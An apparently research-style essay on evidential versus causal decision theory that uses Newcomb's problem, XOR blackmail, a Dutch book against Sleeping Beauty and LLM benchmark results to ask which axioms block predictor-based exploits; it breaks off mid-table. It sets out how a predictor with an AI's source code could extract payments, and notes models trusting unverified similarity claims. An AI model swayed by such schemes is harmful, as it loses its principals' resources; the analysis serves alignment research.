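# What axioms could rule out predictor-based exploitation of AI decision procedures

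## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Two rules dominate the field. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected effects. In most everyday choices the same act meets both standards, so the rules agree. They can disagree when somebody can predict what the agent will do.

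Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 10 November 2014, describes how a researcher could use that gap to take an agent's money. An AI agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a small chance of a costly scandal at a company it has invested in. A researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether the scandal is real, then sends the agent a request for money only if either the agent will pay or there is a scandal, but not both. Once the request has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that there is no scandal, so an agent that follows EDT pays, even though the payment has no influence on the scandal.

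The philosopher David Lewis had complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to an "irrational policy of managing the news". Daniel Dewey, commenting under the post, added that one can get an EDT agent to "pay you a lot for the privilege", and asked, "What axiom(s) for decisions would avoid this general class of exploits?" No other comment takes up the question. A year later, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that work on aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests needs a better decision theory than the standard ones. Their version of the case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operator "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

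### Acts, states and outcomes

Acts are what the agent can do. States are the ways the world may be, apart from what the agent does, and an outcome is what results from an act and a state together. For example, somebody going for a walk can take an umbrella or leave it (acts), and it may rain or stay dry (states). Leaving the umbrella when it rains results in a wet walk (an outcome). The agent gives each state a probability and each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states that lead to them.

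Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so the same weights apply to both acts. In the lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who treats "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as the states. She notices that in either state she has more fun if she does not study, and concludes that she should not study. Her argument is bad because studying makes passing more likely, so the two acts need different weights. Suppose she would pass with probability 0.9 if she studied and 0.2 if she did not. If the utilities of passing and failing are 1 and −8 when she studies, and 5 and −2 when she does not, then studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

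So the weights must sometimes vary with the act. EDT and CDT differ over when. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the two rules into one notation, which they take from J. Dmitri Gallow. They divide each state into downstream factors, C, which the act influences, and upstream factors, K, which it does not:

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K **Pr(K | A)** × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

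CDT: U(A) = Σ_K **Pr(K)** × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

Here u is the utility of the outcome, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent performs act A. The inner sum is the same in both lines and accounts for the effects of the act. The student's exam result is a downstream factor, so both rules count studying's effect on it. The rules differ only in the outer weight, which is Pr(K | A) in EDT and the unconditional probability Pr(K) in CDT. In Lewis's version of CDT, each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its present acts.

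Either weight can seem like the obvious one. To work out how well it will do if it performs A, an agent should presumably consider the possibilities in which it performs A, and in those the probability of K is Pr(K | A). But A cannot affect K, so it seems odd to give A credit for it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of the difference is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it has already put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise, it has left the box empty.

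| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, the same whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility go by dollars. For EDT the values are:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

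Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000. This requires R to be above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that an accuracy of 0.9 gives an expected $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

R does not affect the calculation under CDT. The choice does not causally affect what is in the box, so the probability that the box contains $1,000,000 is the same, p, for both acts. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every p.

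Nozick presumed that with an accuracy of only 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and on the EDT calculation one-boxing still has a much higher expected payoff at 0.6, $600,000 against $401,000. Neal also points out that the calculation requires R to be the agent's own probability given everything it knows, a condition people often leave unstated. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

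People who favour one box point out that those who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. People who favour both boxes reply that the choice can't change whether the million is there. Schwarz illustrates their argument with a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise taking both boxes, so the agent may as well do that without hearing the advice.

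Neal, who defends CDT, counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. He thinks that taking both boxes is right in any version that could be staged with present technology. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that an agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also finds no agreement on which theory is right, and lists XOR blackmail with Newcomb's problem among the cases where the theories disagree.

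### What a representation theorem does

Dewey asked for axioms, but so far there are only formulas. Representation theorems connect the two by showing that if an agent's preferences (its pairwise rankings of options) obey certain axioms, the agent ranks options as if by a particular kind of expected utility.

The simplest example involves no probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two options in a finite set (Completeness), and that if it finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A (Transitivity). Then we can give each option a number so that the agent always ranks options with higher numbers higher. Conversely, an agent whose preferences can be numbered this way must satisfy both axioms. The axioms therefore forbid some patterns of choice. For example, an agent that ranks B above A, C above B and A above C violates Transitivity,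 so no assignment of numbers fits its preferences.

Expected utility takes more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem for lotteries with known probabilities, and its most disputed axiom is Independence: if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, that shared part should make no difference to how the agent ranks them. The economist Maurice Allais found choices that break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents a version with a hundred tickets, one of which wins:

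| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. If they were maximising expected utility, then once the last 66 tickets cancel, the first preference would mean that 34 × u($2,400) is greater than u($0) + 33 × u($2,500), and the second would mean that it is smaller. No utilities satisfy both conditions. Independence forbids holding both preferences together, though neither is objectionable alone.

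Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains that a representation theorem lets us restate the instruction to maximise expected utility as an equivalent instruction to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. This matters for Dewey's question because people can then argue about the axioms one at a time. However, the probabilities that the theorem derives from an agent's preferences need not be the agent's real degrees of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, someone bets as if heads had a probability of 60% when the evidence has led him to believe 40%.

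One common argument for an axiom is that breaking it costs money. In a money pump, an agent with the circular preferences above trades A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A, so it ends up where it began but poorer. Fallenstein's post at first called the researcher's scheme a money pump, then rightly dropped the term. An EDT agent ranks its acts by a number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and the researcher doesn't take it through a cycle of trades. The agent pays once, because it ranks paying above not paying. An axiom that rules out the scheme must therefore concern something other than the ordering of options.

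A likelier candidate is dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state with positive probability. Refusing the researcher is better than paying whether or not there is a scandal, and taking both boxes is better than taking one whether or not the million is there. But the student's reason for not studying was also a dominance argument, so the principle is safe only when the states are suitably independent of the acts. This condition, act–state independence, has two readings.

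On the causal reading, the act must not influence the state, so dominance applies to the scandal and to the contents of the box but not to the exam. On the evidential reading, the act must also not be evidence about the state, so dominance applies to none of the three. The evidential reading requires a different division of Newcomb's problem, into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities R and 1 − R whatever the agent does. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, while taking both pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives the EDT figures above.

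The main theorems assume different answers. Leonard Savage's gives states probabilities that do not vary with the act, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's yields the conditional probabilities of EDT, and Brad Armendt and James Joyce later proved theorems for CDT. The choice of framework is still debated. In *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025), Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's framework for an agent that is part of the world it models.

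### Two versions of the question

Fallenstein remarked that the exploit works by the same mechanism that makes EDT agents take one box. The formulas support this, since the agent uses Pr(K | A) to calculate expected utility in both cases. An axiom that replaces Pr(K | A) with Pr(K) will stop the payments and also make the agent take both boxes. Whether that is a success depends on which choice one thinks is right in Newcomb's problem.

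People who think that taking both boxes is right believe the one-boxer and the trading agent make the same mistake, so an axiom that corrects one agent should correct the other. They ask which axioms make an agent refuse the exploit and take both boxes, which is the *two-box version* of Dewey's question.

People who think that taking one box is right will consider the same axiom very expensive, because it saves the researcher's fee but gives up the million. They need axioms that make an agent refuse the exploit and still take one box. Finding such axioms is the *one-box version* of the question.

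Isaacs and Levinstein show that a rule, at least, can satisfy the one-box version, though Fallenstein's remark might suggest that nothing could. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Its formula has the same shape as the one for CDT, with unconditional weights on K, but K now covers only what lies upstream of the procedure. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction lies downstream of the procedure, and it keeps its money in the scandal case because the scandal does not. Isaacs and Levinstein also mention Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life, before anyone made a prediction. That theory also leads to one box, for reasons unconnected with good news.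 They do think that EDT mismanages the news, but that Newcomb's problem is a poor case for showing it.

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | pays |
| CDT | both boxes | refuses |
| FDT | one box | refuses |

A rule that gives the desired verdicts still needs axioms, and the one-box version looks much harder to axiomatise than the other. At the moment of choice, Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail have the same structure. In each, the agent can give up a sum of money ($1,000 in Newcomb's problem, the researcher's fee in XOR blackmail), and doing so is strong evidence of a good state that the agent cannot influence. An axiom that mentions only the acts available at that moment, their outcomes, and how the states depend on the acts, causally or evidentially, will therefore treat the two cases alike, apart from the size of the stakes. The cases differ in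 what the prediction affected earlier. In Newcomb's problem it determined whether the million went into the box, whereas in XOR blackmail it determined only whether the researcher would write, and had no effect on whether the scandal was real.

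## How a predictor can sell good news to an agent

### The researcher's e-mail

The trading agent in Fallenstein's example thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher has access to the agent's source code and is extremely good at predicting how AI systems respond to simple thought experiments. After finding out whether there is a scandal, the researcher works out whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked, and sends the request in only two situations:

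- (a) there is no scandal, and the agent will pay
- (b) there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay

The e-mail explains this procedure but doesn't say which of the two situations holds. The agent trusts the researcher's honesty and skill. If it pays, situation (a) must hold, so it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, situation (b) must hold, so it loses $150 million to the scandal. An EDT agent pays because it prefers the smaller loss.

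Situation (b) earns the researcher nothing, but the scheme would fail without it. If the researcher wrote only when there was no scandal, the agent could infer from the e-mail that there was none and keep its money. Refusing is bad news only because the researcher also writes to agents that have a scandal and would refuse.

The payment looks much worse if we go back to the time before any e-mail and compare an agent that pays when asked with one that refuses (amounts in millions of dollars):

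| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | gets the e-mail, −100 | no e-mail, −150 | −100.2 |
| Refuser | no e-mail, 0 | gets the e-mail, −150 | −0.6 |

The payer never does better than the refuser. If there is a scandal, both agents lose $150 million, and if there isn't, the payer loses $100 million and the refuser loses nothing. Because scandals are rare, the payer nearly always gets the e-mail and the refuser hardly ever does. A refuser who does get it learns about the scandal without paying anything.

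Before the e-mail arrives, an EDT agent would agree with this comparison. The probability of a scandal is 0.4% whether it plans to pay or to refuse, so its plan is not evidence about the scandal, and refusing is the better plan. Abram Demski pointed out in a comment under the post that an EDT agent who knew of the ploy in advance would have the researcher's e-mails sent straight to its spam folder. On the figures above, an agent that expects to pay if asked should be willing to spend up to $99.6 million on this spam filter. Fallenstein replied that CDT agents do something similar. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a CDT agent would pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box.

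The example works only if the researcher's predictions are very reliable. Suppose the researcher is right about 99% of agents, whether or not they have a scandal, and consider 100,000 agents that refuse to pay. About 400 of them have a scandal, and the researcher writes to 396 of these. The researcher also misjudges 1% of the other 99,600, and so writes to 996 refusers with no scandal. A refuser who holds the e-mail therefore has a 28% chance of a scandal (396 in 1,392) and an expected loss of about $43 million. An EDT agent wouldn't pay $100 million to avoid that, though it would pay $40 million. To collect the full $100 million, the researcher can misjudge no more than about one agent in 500, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be only slightly better than chance.

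XOR blackmail often appears in a smaller version about termites. A predictor with a reputation for honesty writes to the owner of a building that either the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, but not both. An EDT owner pays. CDT and FDT owners refuse, so they receive the letter only if they have termites. "Blackmail" is a loose name, because the predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything.

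### The same table as Newcomb's problem

Once the agent has read the e-mail, its choice looks like this, in millions of dollars:

| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −250 |
| Refuse | 0 | −150 |

Refusing is better by 100 in each column. Now add 250 to every entry. Expected utility comparisons do not depend on where we put the zero of the scale, so this changes nothing about the choice:

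| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 150 | 0 |
| Refuse | 250 | 100 |

This is the table for a Newcomb's problem with $100 million in the transparent box and up to $150 million in the opaque one. Paying corresponds to taking one box, refusing to taking both, and having no scandal to having money in the opaque box. Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome in the termite version gives exactly Newcomb's original table.

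The probabilities match as well. In both problems, with a perfect predictor, the good state is certain if the agent gives up the smaller sum and impossible if it does not. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, we can calculate the two conditional probabilities after the e-mail and imagine a Newcomb predictor whose error rates produce the same probabilities. The causal facts match too, since the agent's act influences neither the scandal nor the contents of the box.

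The two problems therefore have the same table, the same probabilities of the states given each act, and the same causal independence of the states from the acts. An axiom based only on these three things cannot require an agent both to refuse to pay and to take one box. It might allow either choice in both problems, but then it would not rule out the exploit. Adding the agent's unconditional probabilities for the states does not help, because the agent may be equally unsure in both problems.

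This is no obstacle to the two-box version of Dewey's question, but axioms for the one-box version must use some further information.

One possible difference between the problems is what the agent believed before the e-mail came. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that plans to take one box can expect to find the million, while one that plans to take both can expect the opaque box to be empty. In the scandal case, the chance of a scandal is 0.4% on either plan. An axiom about plans could therefore distinguish the problems, which is the idea behind choosing whole policies instead of single acts.

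Another candidate is how the act and the state came to be correlated. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines what goes into the box. In the scandal case, the prediction and the scandal are independent, and together they determine whether the researcher writes. Learning about a common effect can create a correlation between independent causes. For example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn, so finding out that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, even if the two are normally unrelated. Similarly, the e-mail links the agent's payment to the scandal only because the researcher chose the conditions for sending it. FDT uses this sort of causal information.

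### Paying for news without a predictor

A defender of EDT might reply that nobody will ever meet such a researcher. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case, Torture, in which the only prediction is one the agent makes about himself.

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads they will free him, and if it lands tails they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell and sees a light in each. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1, and if it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any future round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

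Suppose John doesn't pay. Then red is evidence of tails, and he should assign probability 0.9 to being tortured. Now suppose he pays. Since he pays whenever he sees red, the lights over the two rounds must be either red then red, or green then red. In the red–red case, the second light was rigged and provides no evidence, so the chance of torture is still 0.9. In the green–red case, the evidence from the two lights cancels out, and the chance is 0.5. John doesn't know which round he is in, so his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore good news, and if John dislikes torture enough, EDT tells him to pay.

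But the coin has already landed, and rigging a light doesn't change the result. People who pay are tortured as often as people who don't. They see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to add false alarms so that each warning is less worrying. They consider Torture a stronger case against EDT than XOR blackmail because it needs no exotic predictor and because John directly tampers with a signal to get better news. They also argue that the evidentialist's usual defence from self-knowledge can't help John, since what matters is what he actually chooses. For readers who object that memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the second round with a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

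The argument depends on how evidence about one's own place in the world should affect beliefs about the world as a whole, which is disputed. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, when John updates his beliefs about the coin, he should treat "I see red now" as evidence only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he is a payer, the probability that he sees red at least once is 0.59, and the probability that he does so and the coin landed tails is 0.495. His probability of torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whatever he does, so an EDT agent keeps its dollar.

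Most people who work on the subject reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein give a variant that does not depend on it. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice and the thesis does not apply. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. Paying costs him at most $2, so EDT recommends it if he would give more than about $60 to avoid being tortured.

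Torture differs from cases in which an agent has a better reason to pay to avoid information. In Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that if it sees the contents, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, and that a reliable predictor will in that case probably have left the opaque box empty. It pays the $1 to keep its later self from making a choice that it now thinks is bad. In Torture, John has no later decision to protect, so he is paying only for the news.

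### Bets that guarantee a loss

John gets nothing for his dollar, but he might still think himself lucky if he goes free. A Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, is harsher because the bets together lose money whatever happens. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one from a variation on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle about memory loss.

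In the original puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her on Monday only, and if it lands tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Halfers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, while thirders think 1/3. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock described a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails, and at each waking she buys one that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. She loses 5 either way, because on tails she makes the second bet twice.

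A halfer who follows EDT avoids the Dutch book because she declines the waking bet. She assumes that if she accepts it and the coin landed tails, she accepts it on both days, so she would lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads. Rachael Briggs later argued that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both immune to Dutch books, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes up.

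Conitzer drops that assumption. In his version Beauty always wakes on both days, and the first coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. The second coin decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment she can buy bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room she can buy bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". If she accepts everything, she always loses 2:

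| Second coin | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 (once) | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 (twice) | −2 |

Bet 1 is worth taking by anybody's standards, since it has an expected profit of 1. Suppose Beauty then wakes up in a white room. Three possibilities remain, all equally likely, and in two of them the second coin landed on "opposite", so that at some point she also wakes in a black room. White and black play exactly the same role in the set-up, so if she accepts the bet now, that is strong evidence that she accepts it in the black room as well. EDT therefore values accepting at

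(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

and she buys the bet. By the same reasoning she buys it in a black room. A CDT agent counts only the bet in front of her. Its expected payout is (2/3) × 33 = 22, which is less than the price of 24, so she turns it down and avoids the sure loss.

On Sunday, a plan always to accept bet 2 has an expected value of −3, but once Beauty wakes and sees the colour of her room, accepting seems to be worth 4. Conitzer explains this as a selection effect. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out a black room followed by a grey one, which is the only case in which accepting in a black room costs her money. The trading agent's e-mail reverses the value of a plan in a similar way, because it rules out the case in which the agent refuses and there is no scandal.

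The bookmaker does not need to know more than Beauty. Someone who sleeps and wakes alongside her, with the same memory loss, could offer all the bets, so she loses even if she knows the whole scheme in advance. The trick does not depend on memory loss either. Conitzer describes two psychological twins, one who wakes whenever Beauty would be in a white room and one who wakes whenever she would be in a black one. They bet from a joint account, and if both follow EDT, they lose in the same way.

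An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. His argument applies when an agent's choice is evidence about similar choices, but he accepts that it does not appear to work when the choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a prediction. He suggests that EDT's defenders might retreat to a version restricted to such cases, though it isn't clear that they could do so coherently. The Dutch book adds to the suspicion of EDT, but it doesn't settle what to do about Newcomb's problem or the e-mail.

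CDT is safe from such bets only under certain conditions. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) argues that a thirder who follows CDT will avoid a Dutch book if she knows from the start which bets she will be offered, her betting does not affect later wakings or the outcomes of other bets, and she is always offered the same bet when she has the same information. Some halfers reject CDT for this puzzle. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does so to answer Hitchcock's argument, which works only against halfers who follow CDT. But Conitzer's bets show that a halfer who follows EDT is not safe either.

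### Why AI systems are exposed

Hardly anyone could predict a stranger's response to an e-mail with only one error in 500, but it may be possible to predict a computer program's response that accurately. Fallenstein's researcher can read the agent's source code, and anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on a draft of the e-mail to see how it responds. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which limits how well anyone can predict a single answer. This randomness protects a model more from the $100 million demand than from a smaller one, because an accuracy of about 68% would be enough if the researcher asked for only $1 million.

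Two instances of an AI model can be as alike as Conitzer's psychological twins, and a system restarted from the same saved state has no memory of its earlier run, just as Beauty has no memory of Monday. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that interacting AI agents often run on models from the same family, and that even models from different companies can behave very similarly. They think it would be wrong to assume that such agents decide independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a related reason for testing decision theory, which is to understand how future AI systems may choose to interact with copies of themselves.

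### What language models choose

In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the main result that models better at decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to favour taking one box.

Oesterheld also wrote most of the questions in DTBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. The best models therefore understand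 these problems very well, but their scores don't show which decision theory they would act on.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. This doesn't establish that capable models are becoming easier to exploit, because FDT also recommends taking one box, and an FDT agent refuses to pay the researcher. Testing whether a model is open to the exploit requires questions on which EDT and FDT disagree.

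The LessWrong post reports a test of one such question on models that were current in early 2026. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, whereas CDT and FDT agents smoke if they enjoy it. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six answered the smoking question, and all six chose to smoke. Those two answers fit FDT, but they also fit an EDT agent that knows its own inclinations well enough to learn nothing new from smoking.

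The author also asked what the models would do if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT values taking only the opaque box at about $991 and taking both at about $1,010, so taking both is better even under EDT. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini did not, although Grok had worked out roughly these figures. These four do not seem to have been applying EDT's formula. This was an informal test with a few prompts per model, and the author warns that the wording may have influenced the answers.

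One of Claude Opus 4.7's answers to the DTBench attitude questions suggests the opposite. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus did not fully agree with EDT, leaving out those that test several things at once. On one question modelled on the smoking lesion, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, even though Cooper thinks that FDT and a self-aware EDT agent would both smoke. Giving up something enjoyable because doing it would be bad news is a smaller version of the mistake of paying the researcher. But a single answer is very weak evidence that Opus would make this mistake elsewhere.

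Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at every level. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the instructions gave a similarity level, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at the highest levels.

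The models' written reasoning suggests that this was not generosity, since they nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. As the score rose, more of them argued that a similar player would make the same choice. Some treated the score as the probability of that, as an EDT agent does with the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent and treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, even when the score was 100%.

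These results do not show that the models would pay for good news, because cooperating with a real copy is not a mistake by the standards of either EDT or FDT. Other results are more worrying for anyone who plans to let such agents handle money. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. If a model gives this much weight to a claimed correlation without checking it, someone might be able to exploit it just by claiming to be a good predictor.

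## Savage's axioms and the independence of acts and states

The best-known representation theorem for choice under uncertainty comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage wanted to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Joyce (1999), in *Savage's Theory*, explains that Savage meant his axioms to be norms of rationality that people could accept without already believing in expected utility.

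Savage starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes, which he calls consequences. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, if the states are rain and sunshine, taking an umbrella assigns a dry walk to rain and a dry walk with a useless umbrella to sunshine. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act. The agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, including those that nobody could perform.

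### The axioms

Bradley (2015) sets out six axioms in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. An event is a set of states, and it is null if the agent never cares which outcomes its acts have in those states.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. |
| P2 | Where two acts have the same outcomes, those outcomes make no difference to how the agent ranks the acts. |
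| P3 | If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers it given any event that is not null. |
| P4 | If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prize. |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6 | If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act in any one of them would not reverse the preference. |

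P2 is the usual formal version of the sure-thing principle. Suppose two bets on tomorrow's weather both pay $10 if it stays dry. If it rains, one gives a concert ticket and the other a theatre ticket. P2 requires an agent that prefers the concert bet to still prefer it if the $10 in both bets becomes $500. Many people violate P2 in the Allais problem by reversing their preference when the shared prize on lottery tickets 35–100 changes from $2,400 to nothing.

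P2 gives a definite meaning to "what the agent prefers if it rains" by defining it as how the agent ranks acts that differ only when it rains. P3 adds that these conditional preferences must agree with the agent's preferences between outcomes. An agent that prefers $100 to a case of wine must also prefer the $100 given rain, or given any election result.

The proof gets from preferences to numbers in steps. P1 and P2 make it possible to write the value of an act as a sum of contributions from separate events. P3 and P4 then allow us to split each contribution into a probability for the event and a utility for the outcome. The test of probability is a bet: an agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows thinks rain more probable. P6 makes these comparisons fine enough to fix exact numbers. The result is a single probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique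 apart from its zero and its unit, such that the agent finds f at least as good as g exactly when

Σ_s P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ_s P(s) × u(g(s))

(The sums are for a finite number of states. With infinitely many, integrals replace them.)

The results in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) identify precisely which of these axioms would stop the trading agent from paying, though the paper does not discuss predictors. Baccelli and Hartmann note that Savage introduced the sure-thing principle only informally, to motivate both P2 and P3. They show that, given P1, each of these two axioms is equivalent to a dominance condition. Both conditions start by dividing the states into events.

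For P2, we compare acts f and g one event at a time, giving them the same outcomes everywhere else. If f is at least as good as g in every such comparison, it must be at least as good overall. P3 applies when f and g each have a single outcome within each event. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every event, f must be at least as good as g, and if f's outcome is also better in some non-null event, f must be strictly better.

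P3 is the familiar dominance argument for refusing to pay the researcher. If the events are "scandal" and "no scandal", P1 and P3 alone rule out the payment. Savage proved the link between P3 and dominance assuming P2, but Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 is unnecessary. An agent with Allais preferences can therefore be as safe from the researcher as one that maximises expected utility.

P5 and P6 together require an infinite set of states, which creates a complication. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post on LessWrong, outlines a proof that an agent satisfying Savage's axioms will sometimes be indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. Each state has probability zero, so improvements that shrink from state to state can add nothing to expected utility. This doesn't help the researcher, because "scandal" and "no scandal" are just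 two events, both with positive probability.

### One decision, two sets of states

Savage assumes that acts and states are independent in setting up his model, not in any of the axioms. As Bradley explains, the states must be both causally and probabilistically independent of the act. The theorem gives each state one probability, whatever the agent does. Acts have no probabilities, because only sets of states have them and an act is not a set of states.

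An agent that chooses its states differently can therefore satisfy every axiom and still pay the researcher. The first example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right with probability 0.99. The left half of the table uses the contents of the opaque box as states, and the right half uses whether the prediction is correct.

| | Million in box | Box empty | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
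|---|---|---|---|---|
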